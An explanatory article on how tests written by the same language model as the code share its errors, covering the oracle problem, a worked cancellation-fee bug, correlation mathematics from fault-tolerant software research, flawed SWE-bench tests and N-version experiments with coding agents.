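# When a Language Model Writes Both the Code and the Tests: Circular Checking and Correlated Errors

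## What a test checks, and when it is an independent check

Circular checking is a weakness in software testing that arises when the same author, human or machine, writes both a program and its tests. If the author misunderstands what the program should do, the same mistake can enter both, and the tests then pass even though the program is wrong. Programmers have long known this problem from testing their own work. The problem matters more now because large language models often write a program and its tests together. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, also use such tests to decide when their work is done.

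A *specification* is a statement of what a program should do, and people or models use it to write the code and the tests. It may be a formal document, a bug report or one sentence in a chat. A test runs the program on a chosen *test input* and compares the output with an *expected result*. The line of code that makes the comparison is an *assertion*, and the test fails if the assertion is false. A *test suite* is a set of tests, and a program passes the suite if it passes every test.

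Testers use the word *oracle* for whatever determines the right result for a given input. In an ordinary test, it is the expected value in the assertion. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work of 1978. When the survey appeared, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically and had made good progress, but a test also needs a way to tell a right output from a wrong one. The difficulty of finding one is the *oracle problem*. Barr and colleagues define an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Real tests use a substitute, and if the expected result it gives is wrong, the test can pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

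### A cancellation rule

Suppose a business has the rule "a booking may be cancelled free of charge up to 24 hours before it starts". A developer gives the sentence to a language model, which writes the following Python function.

```python
def cancellation_fee(starts_at, cancelled_at, fee):
    remaining = starts_at - cancelled_at
    if remaining > timedelta(hours=24):
        return 0
    return fee
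```

The function returns no fee when more than 24 hours remain, and the full fee otherwise. A customer who cancels exactly 24 hours ahead therefore pays the fee, although the rule exempts that customer. The comparison should have been "greater than or equal to" (`>=`).

The developer now asks the model for tests. One of them covers the boundary:

```python
def test_exactly_24_hours():
    start = datetime(2026, 6, 10, 15, 0)
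    cancelled = start - timedelta(hours=24)
    assert cancellation_fee(start, cancelled, 20) == 20
```

The function returns 20, so the test passes. Tests for cancellations two days ahead (no fee) and two hours ahead (fee) also pass. Together, the tests run every line of the function, so line coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, is 100%. The program is still wrong. The code and the first test contain a *shared misreading*, the same wrong interpretation of the specification.

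A colleague who has read the rule correctly would write nearly the same test, with the same input, but end it with `== 0`. That test would fail on the same code. The useful test differs from the useless one only in the expected number, and the model could not have worked out the right number from the program's behaviour.

A suite can also miss a fault even if all its expected results are correct. Clocks in Paris went forward by an hour in the early morning of Sunday 26 March 2023. Suppose a customer has a booking for 10:00 that Sunday and cancels at 09:30 on the Saturday. The clock readings are 24 and a half hours apart, but only 23 and a half hours pass. When two times carry the same time zone, Python subtracts the clock readings and ignores the change, as a developer explained in the discussion of *PEP 615*, a proposal for adding time zone data to the language. If the business means elapsed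 hours, the function therefore waives a fee that is due. *Operators ignore DST*, from the documentation of Whenever, an alternative date library, describes a similar case. When Python adds eight hours to 22:00 on that Saturday, it returns 06:00 instead of 07:00, which has surprised many users over the years.

Changing `>` to `>=` does not fix the error for the customer in Paris. The rule doesn't specify whether hours are clock hours or elapsed hours, and neither the code nor the tests took the case into account, so the error did not come from misreading the rule. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) reserves the word "specification" for the true requirements, because a written document may get them wrong. Studies of language models mostly use it for the written statement, since that is all the model receives. Differences between the written statement and the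 true requirements are another source of error, and a careful reader of the rule could make such an error as easily as a careless one.

### Missed faults and false alarms

A *missed fault* is a wrong program that passes the test suite. A *false alarm* is a correct program that fails it. The model's boundary test can produce both, because the faulty function passes it and a corrected version would fail.

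*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) separates two steps in finding a fault. A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the program's output differ from that of a correct program. It *detects* the fault only if its expected result is also right, so that the test fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. Four possible tests of the cancellation function, with a fee of 20, show how a test can trigger a fault without detecting it.

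| Time before start | Expected fee | Code with `>` | Code with `>=` | Triggers the boundary fault | Detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 0 | passes | passes | no | no |
| 24 hours | 20 | passes | fails | yes | no |
| 24 hours | 0 | fails | passes | yes | yes |
| 24 hours | 10 | fails | fails | yes | no |

The model chose the best possible input but wrote down the wrong expected result. In the clock change case, no test in the suite triggers the fault, so more test inputs could help. They help much less against a misreading, because the model will write a wrong expected result each time it tests the boundary.

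Staats and colleagues put the same matter in logical terms. An oracle is *sound* for a test if every program it passes behaves correctly on that test, and *complete* if it passes every program that behaves correctly on that test. Unsound oracles cause missed faults on inputs that the suite tries, and incomplete oracles cause false alarms. Staats and colleagues point out that testers can know a program is correct for the tests they have run, as testers often claim, only if the oracle is sound. They add that oracles are rarely sound in practice.

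False alarms often come from tests that are stricter than the specification. A sorting function has to put items in order without losing any. If two items have equal keys, either may come first, unless the specification requires a "stable" sort, which preserves their original order. A test that accepts only one order for items with equal keys imposes an unstated requirement, as *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes, and rejects correct programs.

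Researchers also face the oracle problem when they judge whether a model's code or tests are right. They usually rely on *hidden tests*, which the code's author never sees, or on a *reference implementation*, a program they assume is correct and run on each input to get the expected output. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, uses hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure. An agent receives the text of the report and the project's code, and edits the code. The evaluators then run tests that failed before the original human fix and passed after it. They also run tests that passed both before and after that fix, to check that the agent's edit broke nothing else.

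Hidden tests can be wrong too. In one SWE-bench task, a user had complained that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored a certain option. The hidden test required a warning with exact wording that the maintainers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see. When OpenAI had developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, 61.1% were flagged for tests that might reject valid solutions. This count errs toward flagging, because the harshest of three reviewers decided each case. OpenAI kept 500 tasks as a cleaner set, SWE-bench Verified, and in February 2026 it audited those that models often failed. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole set may well be lower, because the audited tasks were selected for frequent failures.

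A successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, is little better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests, which cause false alarms, and others have tests that check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass.

Reference implementations have a similar limit. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compares generated tests with several accepted solutions to the same problem, but does not treat the solutions' agreement as proof that they are correct, because they may share undiscovered defects. In studies of generated code, "correct" normally means that a program passed the hidden tests or matched the reference. This is a far better standard than the model's own tests, but it can still accept incorrect programs and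 reject correct ones.

### Tests of intent and regression tests

The model could have written the same assertion, that the charge is 20 at exactly 24 hours, without misreading the rule, by running the function and copying its output into the test. The central point of *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, is that the useful question about an oracle is what one would cite to defend its verdict. Just over half of those studies use oracles that reach a verdict without a specification.

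A test of intended behaviour takes its expected result from the specification. A *regression test* records what the code does now, so it fails if that behaviour later changes. This is useful when the code is right. If the function had used `>=`, a test that recorded a fee of zero at 24 hours would catch a later change to `>`. But because a regression test takes its expected result from the current code, it accepts any faults already in that code.

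Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, distinguish "hardening" tests, which protect against future regressions, from "catching" tests, which find a regression or a fault in the change under review. They argue that research on automatic test generation has mostly stayed in what they call the Regression Only Trap. Its tools require every new test to pass on the current version of the code, so the tests cannot catch faults in that version, whether new or old. The requirement is popular because it avoids the oracle problem. The tools treat the current output as the expected one, so nobody has to work out what the correct output is.

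Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect of this in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They took 145 past pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults in them, such as replacing one comparison operator with another. They kept only faults that the project's own test suite missed but some other test could detect. For each fault, they gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the old code and the faulty new code and had it write a test. The model had up to six rounds to revise the test until it passed.

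Between 8.4% and 16.9% of the tests, depending on the project, were "fault-enforcing", meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, like the model's boundary test for cancellations. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and an ordinary tool would have discarded those because they failed on the code it was given. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions. When the researchers carried the fault-enforcing tests forward through later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% still passed on code containing the fault at the end, and most of the rest dropped out only because somebody had rewritten the code they tested. A developer who corrects such a fault sees a test fail and has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

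The faults were artificial and the test writer was one small model, so the exact shares may not carry over to other settings. The overall pattern is hard to avoid, though, because a loop that revises each test until it passes on faulty code can only end with a test that misses the fault or one that would fail if the fault were fixed.

### Three ways of working, and two meanings of "independent"

Experiments on models that test their own code mostly compare three arrangements. In the first, a model writes tests from the specification alone, in a fresh conversation that contains no code. In the second, it writes them with the code in view, with or without the specification. In the third, one agent writes the code and then the tests in a single session, so its earlier output stays in the conversation. Language models generate text based on everything before it, so in a single session a faulty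 function becomes part of the input for the tests. Konstantinou and colleagues compared all of these arrangements and found that tests from the specification alone detected the most faults.

For the cancellation rule, a model that works from the specification alone cannot copy the `>` from the code, because it never sees the code. It can still read "up to 24 hours before" as excluding the 24-hour mark, for the same reason as the model that wrote the code.

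People call tests of this kind "independent", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that the code and tests come from *separate contexts*, so that neither was visible while the other was being written. It can also mean that their errors are statistically *independent*, so that knowing the code is wrong does not change the chance that the tests miss the error. An engineer can arrange separate contexts, but statistical independence has to be measured. How much a passing suite is worth depends on how far the errors depart from statistical independence.

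*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-repair system in which one agent writes a test from the bug report and the unrepaired code, without access to the repair, and another agent repairs the code without permission to change the test. The paper calls the tests independent in their generation context and write permissions, but not statistically, because the two agents can still misinterpret the report in the same way. Both agents start from the same underlying model. The paper gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition repairs and tests only the ordinary case and sees the test pass, and asking it for more tests may not help.

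Reference implementations vary in the same way. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed reference above a comparison among existing programs, and they rank agreement among several programs written by the same model last. Their ranking is a conceptual argument about how much independence one can assume from each kind, and they have not measured the error rates.

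## How correlation changes what a passing suite tells you

Suppose a language model writes a program and a test suite for each of many tasks, in separate contexts. To keep the algebra simple, assume each task has one characteristic fault, like the `>` in the cancellation function. On a given task, the program contains the fault with probability *a*, and the suite would fail to detect it with probability *b*. If the task is the only thing connecting the program and the suite, the probability of a missed fault on that task is *ab*.

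Both probabilities vary from task to task. With E[ ] for the average over tasks, the overall rate of missed faults is E[ab]. It is tempting to estimate this rate by multiplying the two averages, E[a] and E[b], but that ignores the covariance of *a* and *b*, which is the average of (a − E[a])(b − E[b]). Multiplying out the brackets gives

E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if the tests often miss errors on the same tasks where the code is often wrong. For this to happen, the coder and the tester need only have difficulty with some of the same tasks.

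### A worked case

The following table uses invented numbers for 10,000 tasks, of which 10% are hard.

| | Ordinary tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the code is wrong (*a*) | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Chance that the suite misses the fault (*b*) | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Wrong programs | 450 | 600 | 1,050 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 45 | 540 | 585 |

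Multiplying the two averages gives an estimate that 1.9% of tasks end in a missed fault (10.5% × 18%). The true figure is 5.9%, three times as high, and nearly all the missed faults are on hard tasks.

A developer whose code passes its tests wants to know how likely the code is to be wrong. If there are no false alarms, all 8,950 correct programs pass, along with the 585 wrong ones that the tests miss. So 6.1% of passing programs are wrong, compared with the 2.1% calculated from the averages.

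If the language model writes five suites for each task, all in separate contexts, and a program is accepted only if it passes all five, the averages predict missed faults on 0.002% of tasks, or one in 50,000. The actual rate is 3.5%. The four extra suites catch almost all of the 45 faults that the first suite missed on ordinary tasks, but they miss 354 of the 540 it missed on hard tasks. Once one suite has missed a fault, the task is probably a hard one, and a second suite misses the same fault 84% of the time.

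Measuring the miss rate on real faults only partly solves the problem. Faults are concentrated on hard tasks, so the suites miss 56% of them (585 of 1,050), although the average of *b* over tasks is 18%. A team that measured the 56% would get the right answer for one suite. But if it assumed that each further suite also misses 56% of the remaining faults, it would predict missed faults on 0.6% of tasks after five suites, still far below 3.5%.

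Test suites can miss most faults, though a miss rate of 90% on hard tasks may look extreme. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) studied faults in code written by language models and found that test suites detected at most about 30% of them, even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour.

Uneven difficulty also has large effects in real data. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined an older language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 mathematics problems. The model's average solve rate was 27%. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right on 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Checkers can share blind spots too. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers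 were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. The judges were not test suites, so the figures don't apply directly to code, but shared blind spots limit repeated checking there too.

### Two programs from one process: Eckhardt and Lee

The mathematics comes from 1980s research on fault-tolerant software. Engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking the majority output. They hoped the versions would fail independently, as is commonly assumed of hardware components. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why keeping the teams apart does not make the failures independent.

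They treat writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that the development process could produce. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on x. Later authors call θ the *difficulty function*. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the versions are independent draws from a single population and that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. On a given input, two versions then both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

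P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance of θ is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and two versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even though the teams worked in perfect isolation. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is chosen at random and both coins are tossed, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

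The excess is small there because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on difficulty for software, so they assumed a distribution they considered reasonable, in which most inputs cause no failures and a few cause up to 10% of versions to fail. A single version failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it took seventeen in their model. They also showed that on inputs where more than half of the possible versions fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

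John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment with human programmers found the dependence in practice. The theory explains it but can't give its size for a particular project. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that estimating θ for one input would take many separately written programs, and concludes that the dependence has to be measured.

The same mathematics applies to repeated test suites from one source, with faults in place of inputs. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) prove that the share of faults that escape two rounds of the same fault-finding procedure is at least the square of the share that escapes one. In the worked case, one suite misses 56% of the faults. Two suites would miss 31% if their misses were independent, but they miss 47%.

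### Two different processes: Littlewood and Miller

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption of a single population. Their two versions come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The developers still work in isolation, so on a given input both versions fail with probability θA(x)θB(x), and the average is

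P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

If A and B are the same process, the covariance becomes the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. If they differ, the covariance may be smaller, or even negative when the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B. With negative covariance, the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

If the tester in the worked case were replaced with one that misses 20% of faults on ordinary tasks and none on hard ones, the average miss rate over tasks would still be 18%. But the share of tasks with a missed fault would fall from 5.9% to 0.9%, below the 1.9% expected from the averages.

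However, low correlation is not a goal in itself. A tester that misses 60% of faults on every task, hard or ordinary, has zero covariance with the code, but it lets through faults on 6.3% of tasks, more than the original tester.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues looked for such patterns in an experiment on railway signalling software. Students searched two simulated programs, each with eight planted faults, either by reading the code (27 students) or by testing it (36). In one program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another. The covariance for this program was negative, and the researchers calculated that a reader and a tester together would miss 17.9% of its faults, compared with 21.7% if their misses were independent and 25.3% for two readers. In the other program the covariance was slightly positive,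 but a reader and a tester would still do better than two readers or two testers. Sixteen faults are a small sample, and the researchers calculated the joint figures from separate miss rates and did not observe actual pairs, but the experiment shows that negative covariance can arise with real people and plausible faults.

### How a program and its tests differ from two programs

Writing code and writing tests are different activities, even if one language model does both, so the formula for *a* and *b* is the Littlewood and Miller kind, and no theorem guarantees a positive covariance. There is good reason to expect one when the model writes both from the same ambiguous sentence, but only measurement can confirm it. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies when one process produces several suites or several programs.

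Two programs running side by side fail together on an input whenever both outputs are wrong, even if the outputs differ. But a wrong expected result in a test hides a fault only if it matches the program's wrong output. The expected fee of 20 matched at exactly 24 hours, while a fee of 10 would not have. A suite can also miss a fault because it never tries an input that triggers it. Two programs running side by side avoid this problem because both receive every input.

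The classical theory covers wrong expected results less fully. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, treated test suites as random draws, much as Eckhardt and Lee had treated programs. They noted that whatever judges the outputs may be wrong, but concentrated on the case where it is always right. In tests written by a language model, the expected result is often the least reliable part.

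### What a shared context adds

So far, the program and the suite have shared only the task. If the model writes the tests in the same session as the code, the product *ab* no longer gives the chance of a missed fault, even on a single task, because the suite's chance of missing the fault depends on which code the model wrote.

Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the older models to cover this situation. They call anything that varies by chance and affects both developments a *common influence*, for example a clarification sent to both teams. Applied to code and tests, their result has the form

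P(missed fault) = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b) + E[c]

Here *c* is the covariance that remains within a single task because of common influences. For the cancellation rule, one such influence might be how the language model happened to read "up to 24 hours" in that session. If the code is wrong, the model probably misread the phrase, and tests written in the same session are more likely to follow that misreading.

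If seeing faulty code raises the miss rate on ordinary tasks from 10% to 40% but does not change it on hard tasks, missed faults in the worked case rise from 585 to 720 per 10,000 tasks, even though the tasks are no harder. Such an effect would explain why Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written after faulty code detect fewer faults. Writing the code and tests in separate contexts can remove *c*, but it does not change Cov(a, b).

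Sharing information can also help. If the business tells both the coder and the tester that the 24-hour mark is free of charge, they have more in common, but both *a* and *b* fall. Salako and Strigini describe the same trade-off between human teams. Boeing decided not to have separate teams develop versions of the software for its 777 aircraft because isolating them would have impeded communication. Salako and Strigini reply that teams don't have to choose between complete isolation and unrestricted sharing. They prove that if a common influence pushes both developments in the same direction, replacing it with two separate draws from the same distribution never increases joint failures on average, provided everything else stays the same. For a language model, this would mean interpreting an unclear rule afresh for the tests instead of passing on the coder's interpretation.

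### Why false alarms weaken a failing test

The worked case assumed that suites never reject correct programs. A failing test was then proof of a fault. With false alarms, it is only evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

odds that failing code is wrong = odds before testing × (share of wrong programs that fail ÷ share of correct programs that fail)

If the suite rejects the same share of correct programs as wrong ones, a failure is not evidence either way. If it rejects correct programs more often than wrong ones, a failure is evidence that the code is right. The assertion in the language model's boundary test for cancellations rejects correct programs more often.

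Suppose all the misses on hard tasks come from assertions like this one. Then the suites that miss the fault also reject correct code, so the false alarm rate on hard tasks is 90%, the same as the miss rate. Suppose also that ordinary tasks have no false alarms. The 10,000 tasks now divide as follows.

| | Wrong code, fails | Correct code, fails | Wrong code, passes | Correct code, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
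| Ordinary tasks | 405 | 0 | 45 | 8,550 |
| Hard tasks | 60 | 360 | 540 | 40 |
| All tasks | 465 | 360 | 585 | 8,590 |

Before testing, the odds that a program is wrong are 1,050 to 8,950. The suites fail 44% of wrong programs and 4% of correct ones, so a failure multiplies those odds by 11, and a program that fails has a 56% chance of being wrong. Without false alarms, that chance would be 100%. False alarms also make a passing result slightly less informative, since 6.4% of passing programs are wrong instead of 6.1%.

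On the hard tasks, which these totals don't show separately, only 14% of the programs that fail are wrong, compared with 93% of those that pass. Repairing code on these tasks until the suite passes will mostly replace correct programs with wrong ones. Generating more candidates does not help either. Iyengar proves that if a system submits a random candidate from those its checker accepts, its success rate cannot exceed the share of accepted candidates that are correct. On the hard tasks, with a new suite for each candidate, that share is 7%.

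Real false alarm rates need not follow this pattern, but they seem to vary with difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studied language models that judge solutions without tests. Problem difficulty mainly affected how often the judges recognised correct solutions, and the ability of the model that wrote a solution affected how easily they detected its errors. A miss rate or false alarm rate measured on one model's output may therefore not hold for another's.

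### Measuring correlation with φ

Researchers often summarise the overlap between two lists of failures with the φ (phi) correlation. Let pA and pB be the shares of cases in which A and B fail, and pAB the share in which both fail. Then

φ = (pAB − pA pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB))

The numerator is the number of joint failures beyond what independence predicts, and the denominator rescales it to lie between −1 and 1. φ is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when joint failures are exactly as frequent as independence predicts. In the worked case with separate contexts, the correlation between "the code is wrong" and "the suite would miss the fault" is 0.34.

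The φ of 0.34 depends on the mix of tasks. φ is zero within the ordinary tasks and within the hard tasks, so the 0.34 comes entirely from pooling them. If only 1% of the tasks were hard, φ would drop to 0.06, even though the coder and the tester would perform just as before on each kind of task.

The possible range of φ also depends on the error rates. If program A fails on 1% of inputs and program B on 10%, and B fails every time A does, φ is only 0.30, even though B offers no protection against A's failures. Two programs that each fail on 1% of inputs and never fail together have a φ of −0.01, which is close to the value for independent failures (0) but is the best possible result at those error rates. If a program never fails, φ is undefined because its denominator is zero. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, excluded 615 of 761 pairs of programs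 written in different languages for this reason.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compare the number of failures two programs share with the number expected by chance, given how often each program fails. If two programs fail 20 and 10 of 100 tests, the expected number of shared failures is 2 (20 × 10 ÷ 100). This baseline treats all tests as equally likely to cause a failure, so differences in test difficulty show up as correlation. The researchers reduce this problem by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

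*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a paper on agents that repair code, reports that the dependence between errors changes with how strict the threshold for accepting a repair is. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single coefficient could capture a pattern that varies from input to input. The share of wrong programs that pass and the share of correct programs that fail are more useful than φ for deciding how far to trust a passing suite, especially if researchers report them separately for easy and hard tasks.

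## Whether programs by different models fail on the same inputs

Researchers have far more data on how often two programs fail together than on how often a program and its tests do. The two questions are closely related, because a tester who writes an expected result has to work out what the program should return for one input, and a second program does the same for every input. If programs by different models return the same wrong answers, having a different model write the tests gives limited protection against those errors.

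### Twenty-seven students and a million inputs

The best-known measurement predates language models. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities separately write a small anti-missile program from the same specification. The program reads radar echoes as points in a plane, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes/no results. Each student's program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all the programs.

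Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference implementation. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

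Programmers trained at different universities still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all 323. Given how often each program failed, we would expect less than one shared failure if the failures were independent.

About half the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification required a comparison function with limited precision, so the results differed in borderline cases. Other students, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to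 debug.

Programs that share a fault do not necessarily fail on the same inputs. The cosine error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but made two programs fail together on only eight inputs. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently different errors in these programs that caused correlated failures, because some special cases were difficult in several parts of the problem.

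Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of running several versions side by side, and his former students objected that a more disciplined development process would have prevented most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had shown this experimentally, and that a later NASA experiment with 20 programs had also produced evidence against independent failures. They had concluded only that failures were not independent for this problem, and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless.

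Majority voting worked well on their programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a single program failed on an average of 698 inputs per million and a majority vote of three failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. Part of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, and it fell to 11-fold when that program was excluded. In the NASA data, the improvement ranged from twofold to 64-fold depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated, and it was smallest where the programs were most reliable.

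### The same specification given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They ran 23 models, each through one of five agent products such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model for a program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 screening tests. Of the other 21, four returned a wrong answer and 17 crashed or did not deliver a usable program.

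| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of a single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures predicted by independence | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | 37 | 131 |

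The agents' programs were more reliable on average than the students', and more than half of them never failed. Joint failures were 3.7 times as common as expected if the programs failed independently, compared with about ten times for the students. The lower ratio does not mean the agents' failures were more diverse, because one program failed often enough to raise the expected number substantially. Of the 115 joint failures expected by chance, about 85 would involve that program. Among programs written in the same language, the expected number was 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal, but the observed number was 419 for each language.

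Programs written in different languages or by different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. Leaving out the majority of pairs, for which φ is undefined, this was true of 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages. It was true of pairs from different agent products only a little less often than of pairs from the same product (55% against 65%). The choice of agent did matter a good deal to whether programs failed at all, since none of Codex's 11 accepted programs did.

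Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) encloses them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

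A less common failure arose because the specification does not settle whether a program must measure an angle on its inner side, between 0 and 180 degrees, or may measure the other side and adjust the threshold to match. Both methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but they can differ in very close cases with the limited-precision comparison function. Some Gemini programs used a different method from the reference implementation. Ron and colleagues counted the resulting differences as failures, though either method is defensible under the specification.

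#### What majority voting could and could not fix

Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs, 17,296 in all. A group failed on an input if at least two of its members did. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group still failed on 419 inputs.

The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others fail together on ten more. At least two of the 18 appear in 5,406 of the possible groups of three, and the other two appear together in 46. These add up to 5,452, exactly the number of groups that failed at least once. The circle error is the likely cause of the 18 programs' shared failures. On those 419 inputs, a program picked at random is wrong 38% of the time and a group of three is wrong 31%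 of the time. Voting barely helps because two programs with the same fault outvote a correct third.

Most of the improvement from 387 to 131 therefore came from outvoting the one program with 10,469 failures. Without it, the others fail on 173 inputs on average, and groups of three still fail on between 120 and 140. The students' programs gained much more from voting, even without the worst of them, because their faults were more scattered, and no input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail.

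The experiment used one problem and one program per configuration, so another run could produce a different cluster. But it shows that 18 programs written in three languages by models from several vendors can all have effectively the same fault.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks, 224 problems from programming contests. They asked twelve models for solutions in five languages, using three kinds of prompt: one asked only for a solution, one asked the model to reason step by step, and one asked for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced about 200,000 programs. They discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests, as an engineer would probably do before using a program in a voting system. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases per problem, such as inputs of the maximum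 permitted size, and took the expected results from human-written solutions.

The overlap statistic is the number of shared failures beyond what chance predicts, divided by the standard deviation (the typical size of a chance deviation). A value of 0 indicates independence. Among programs that failed at least one test, the average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Overlap was significantly greater than chance for about 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases.

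The difference between 2.04 and 3.39 looks larger than it is, because the statistic grows with the number of tests. For T tests it equals φ√(T − 1), so two programs that fail exactly the same tests score 3 on ten tests and about 4.4 on the edge cases. Converted to φ, the averages are roughly 0.68 and 0.77. Both are high, which is more striking than the difference between them. Edge cases may well make failures more correlated, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

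Nogueira and colleagues measured how much this overlap reduces the benefit of majority voting. They calculated how much a vote would improve on the individual programs if their failures were independent, and then what share of that improvement actual votes achieved. For example, if single programs were fully correct 80% of the time and an independent vote would reach 90%, an actual vote that reached 84% would score 0.4.

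| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Overall, voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain, and adding more programs did not help. Using different models made the most difference, while changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unusual solution. A developer who rewords a request and gets the same answer has therefore learned little from the agreement.

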